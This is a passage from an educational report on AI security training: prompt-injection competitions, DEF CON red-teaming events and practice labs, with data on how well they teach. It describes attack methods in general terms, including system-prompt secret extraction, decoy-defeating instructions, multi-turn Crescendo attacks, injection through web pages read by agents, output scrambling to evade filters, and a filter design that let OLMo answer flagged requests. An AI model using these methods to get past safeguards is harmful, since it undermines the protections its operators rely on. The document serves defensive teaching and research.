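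Kakkad and colleagues also report that students' field of study was related to whether they preferred CTFs for learning, with a value of 0.006. They made the same statistical mistake as in their survey of professionals, and the formula they print gives 0.0015 rather than 0.006. The correct p-value is about 0.07, so the result is not significant.

### Prompt-injection competitions

The best-known games use prompt injection, which requires no programming. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a model to reveal a secret in its system prompt despite a series of defences. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports on a worldwide competition that collected about 600,000 prompts. It had ten challenges, which the organisers had thought were robust. Players solved nine within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth.

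In that competition, 7.7% of the prompts players tried in the practice area worked, compared with 83.2% of those they submitted for a score. The second figure is high because players mostly submitted prompts they had already tested, so it is a poor measure of how likely a new prompt is to work. The gap gives an idea of how much trial and error players did.

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest in which teams could build defences as well as attack them. Each team had to protect a secret in a system prompt by adding instructions, a filter written in Python and a second language model that checked the output. A model that refuses every request never leaks anything, so the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary requests. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences. Teams then attacked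 one another's defences, and all 44 failed at least once.

The winning defences all put false secrets in the prompt as decoys. Attackers noticed the same wrong answer recurring and told the model to ignore it. Participants often guessed correctly that other teams' defences would be similar to their own. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack. This fits the idea that practising one helps with the other, though strong teams may just be good at both.

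Persistence also seemed to help. Based on the published percentages, attackers extracted the secret in about 3% of chats where they sent a single message, compared with about 11% where they sent four to seven. Some of that difference may arise because attackers kept going when they were already close.

In later competitions, participants tried to trigger actions rather than extract secrets. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), they attacked an agent that read email and could use tools, much like the lamp shop's. Dziemian and colleagues' competition, described earlier, hid the models' names, so participants had to discover each model's weaknesses for themselves. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

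Results like these are useful to people who build defences, but they are weak evidence of learning, because a player who scores well may have had the skills before the contest. The figures also leave out people who gave up. At the 2024 contest, 163 teams registered, 65 attacked a defence and 35 extracted a secret.

### Public red teaming at DEF CON

AI Village is a group that runs events at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. In 2022 it let visitors there play with programs that generate images. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* admits that this did not teach people machine-learning security, though it may have inspired some of them to learn it. The group wanted something more people could take part in than its existing contest on malware detectors, which required knowledge of both machine learning and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code).

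The result was a much larger event in 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers sorted the questions into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, so much of the event was not about security in the sense used here. The most successful methods, such as asking the model to play a role, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

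AI Village suggests limiting the number of messages in easier challenges. If each conversation allows only one message, a player with 12 messages has to think of 12 different approaches and can't use them all on one conversation. The limit would probably teach players more about how models fail, but it would rule out the longer attacks that did well in the 2024 contest.

AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says that the 2023 format did not uncover unknown flaws. The 2024 event therefore gave participants a document describing what a model called OLMo was meant to do, and asked them to show that it regularly did something else. AI Village explained beforehand that anyone can dismiss a single example as chance, so a report needed a set of examples and a measurement of how often the model behaved that way.

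In *To Err is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report that 495 people wrote 200 reports in two days. The judges sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only one instance of a known weakness. One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that got past the model's safeguards and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, which encouraged him to continue. They later stopped paying for single jailbreaks because there were so many. After several conversations with the judges, he produced evidence of systematic failures and won $2,350, almost a third of all the prize money paid.

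His story is better evidence of learning than any attendance figure because it shows a change in how he worked. He was used to ordinary software, where one working attack proves a flaw, and he learned to measure how often an attack works, which matters for AI. McGregor and colleagues say that several other participants made similar progress, but they organised the event and did not test anyone's skills, so their account may be generous. This progress also took a lot of individual feedback, which a website that only accepts or rejects a flag can't provide.

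For the third event, AI Village asked participants to find gaps and errors in the tests themselves. This is useful practice for engineers who must decide whether to trust a supplier's test results.

Public red teaming can also have little to do with attackers. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in several languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Participants could learn a good deal about bias from this exercise without learning how to protect an agent.

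### Open practice labs

An engineer who misses these events can run exercises at any time. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* contains 12 challenges from a course that its AI red team taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Anyone with access to a language model through Microsoft's cloud can use them.

In two of the challenges, the player tries to get a model to reveal a file of passwords, and in two others, to extract a secret from a system prompt. Five use Crescendo, a method that leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages. In the other three, the player edits a web page that the model will read. These three are the closest to what happened to the lamp shop. The challenges progress from easy to hard, and some later ones add safeguards to an earlier task.

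In the basic set-up, learners judge for themselves whether they have succeeded, with no flag to confirm it. A trainer can connect the labs to CTFd, a platform that tracks players' progress and ranks them. Microsoft also offers ten accompanying videos, including three on automating attacks, which help engineers measure a success rate instead of relying on one lucky prompt. Neither page includes results from learners.

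### Evidence that practice works better

None of these studies or events compared hands-on practice with a lecture or reading, so the case for practice in AI security still rests largely on evidence from general security education. Kakkad and colleagues cite a course by Nelson and Shoshitaishvili that taught ordinary security through challenges. Students found it demanding, but most said they had learned something new. Kakkad and colleagues also cite two studies that found competitive games were effective for teaching and increased students' interest in security. These results make it plausible that practice would also help with AI security, though students' own reports of learning can't replace a test.

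Some recent experiments in neighbouring subjects have designs that AI security trainers could borrow, even though their results would not carry over:

- *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared a lecture with four practical exercises. The subject was how to study with AI.
- *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) randomly assigned students to see a security flaw in their own code or in a textbook example.
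- *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) randomly chose 76 of 151 US adults for a three-minute lesson on threats that involve AI, then gave everyone the same 18-question test.

In the first of these, the practical group also received a short explanation before each exercise and time to reflect, because beginners need guidance. With similar help, the 15 Carnegie Mellon students might have got further with the poisoning exercise. Kakkad and colleagues plan to add hints and make the difficulty increase more gradually.

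For AI security, one group could attack a practice agent while another spent the same time on a lecture. Both could then review an agent they had never seen. Suppose 50% of the lecture group would find its main weakness, and 70% of the practice group would. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90 people

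That is far more than Kakkad and colleagues had, but the 2024 event at DEF CON attracted more than enough.

### What players don't practise

Most of these exercises reward tricking a chatbot. All 12 of Microsoft's challenges are attacks, and only one of the company's ten videos is mainly about defence. Attacking teaches engineers not to trust a model's refusals, but engineers who are good at getting passwords out of a chatbot may still not know how to design a secure tool for issuing refunds.

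Even the contest with a defence phase ruled out the best defence, which is to keep the secret out of the prompt. The rules placed the secret in the system prompt and let teams add only instructions and filters. An engineer designing a real system can leave the secret out, as OWASP's advice on hidden context implies. Participants who watched all 44 defences fail may have concluded that the secret didn't belong in the prompt, but the contest gave them no points for this.

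Skills learned on one model may also fail to carry over to another. The 2024 contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long since replaced. One of the winning teams scrambled the capital letters in the output to hide the secret, then had a second model restore them. This worked with GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 could not restore the text reliably, so the team had to use lower-case letters with it. Attacks can transfer better than this. Dziemian and colleagues found that when they tried attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against other models. An engineer is therefore better off remembering why an attack worked than memorising its wording.

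### Defending, investigating and redesigning

A better defence exercise would let players change the whole system. A trainer could give them the lamp shop's first design, in which the agent can send any amount to any bank account, and tell them to assume that an attacker controls the model. Players would rewrite the refund tool. One script would then attempt forged, repeated and oversized refunds, while another sent honest customer requests. The score would depend on the money lost and the number of honest customers served, so nobody could win by switching off refunds.

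In an investigation exercise, players could receive the shop's records from the weekend of the attack and work out which emails misled the model. They would have to decide what to save before restarting anything. The trainer could leave out the model's exact version so that players learn why their replay gives a different result. Participants in JCDC.AI's tabletop exercises rehearse decisions like these through discussion, but players in this exercise would also have to find the evidence.

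A weakness in the system used at the 2024 DEF CON event would make a good redesign exercise. The system paired the model OLMo with a separate filter, WildGuard, to catch harmful requests. While checking reports, McGregor and colleagues found that when the filter caught a request, the system sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. OLMo could still answer, which a fixed refusal in code would have prevented. Participants weren't shown this part of the design. A trainer could give players the diagram, ask them to find and correct the weakness, and then swap in a different model to see whether the corrected system still refuses harmful requests.
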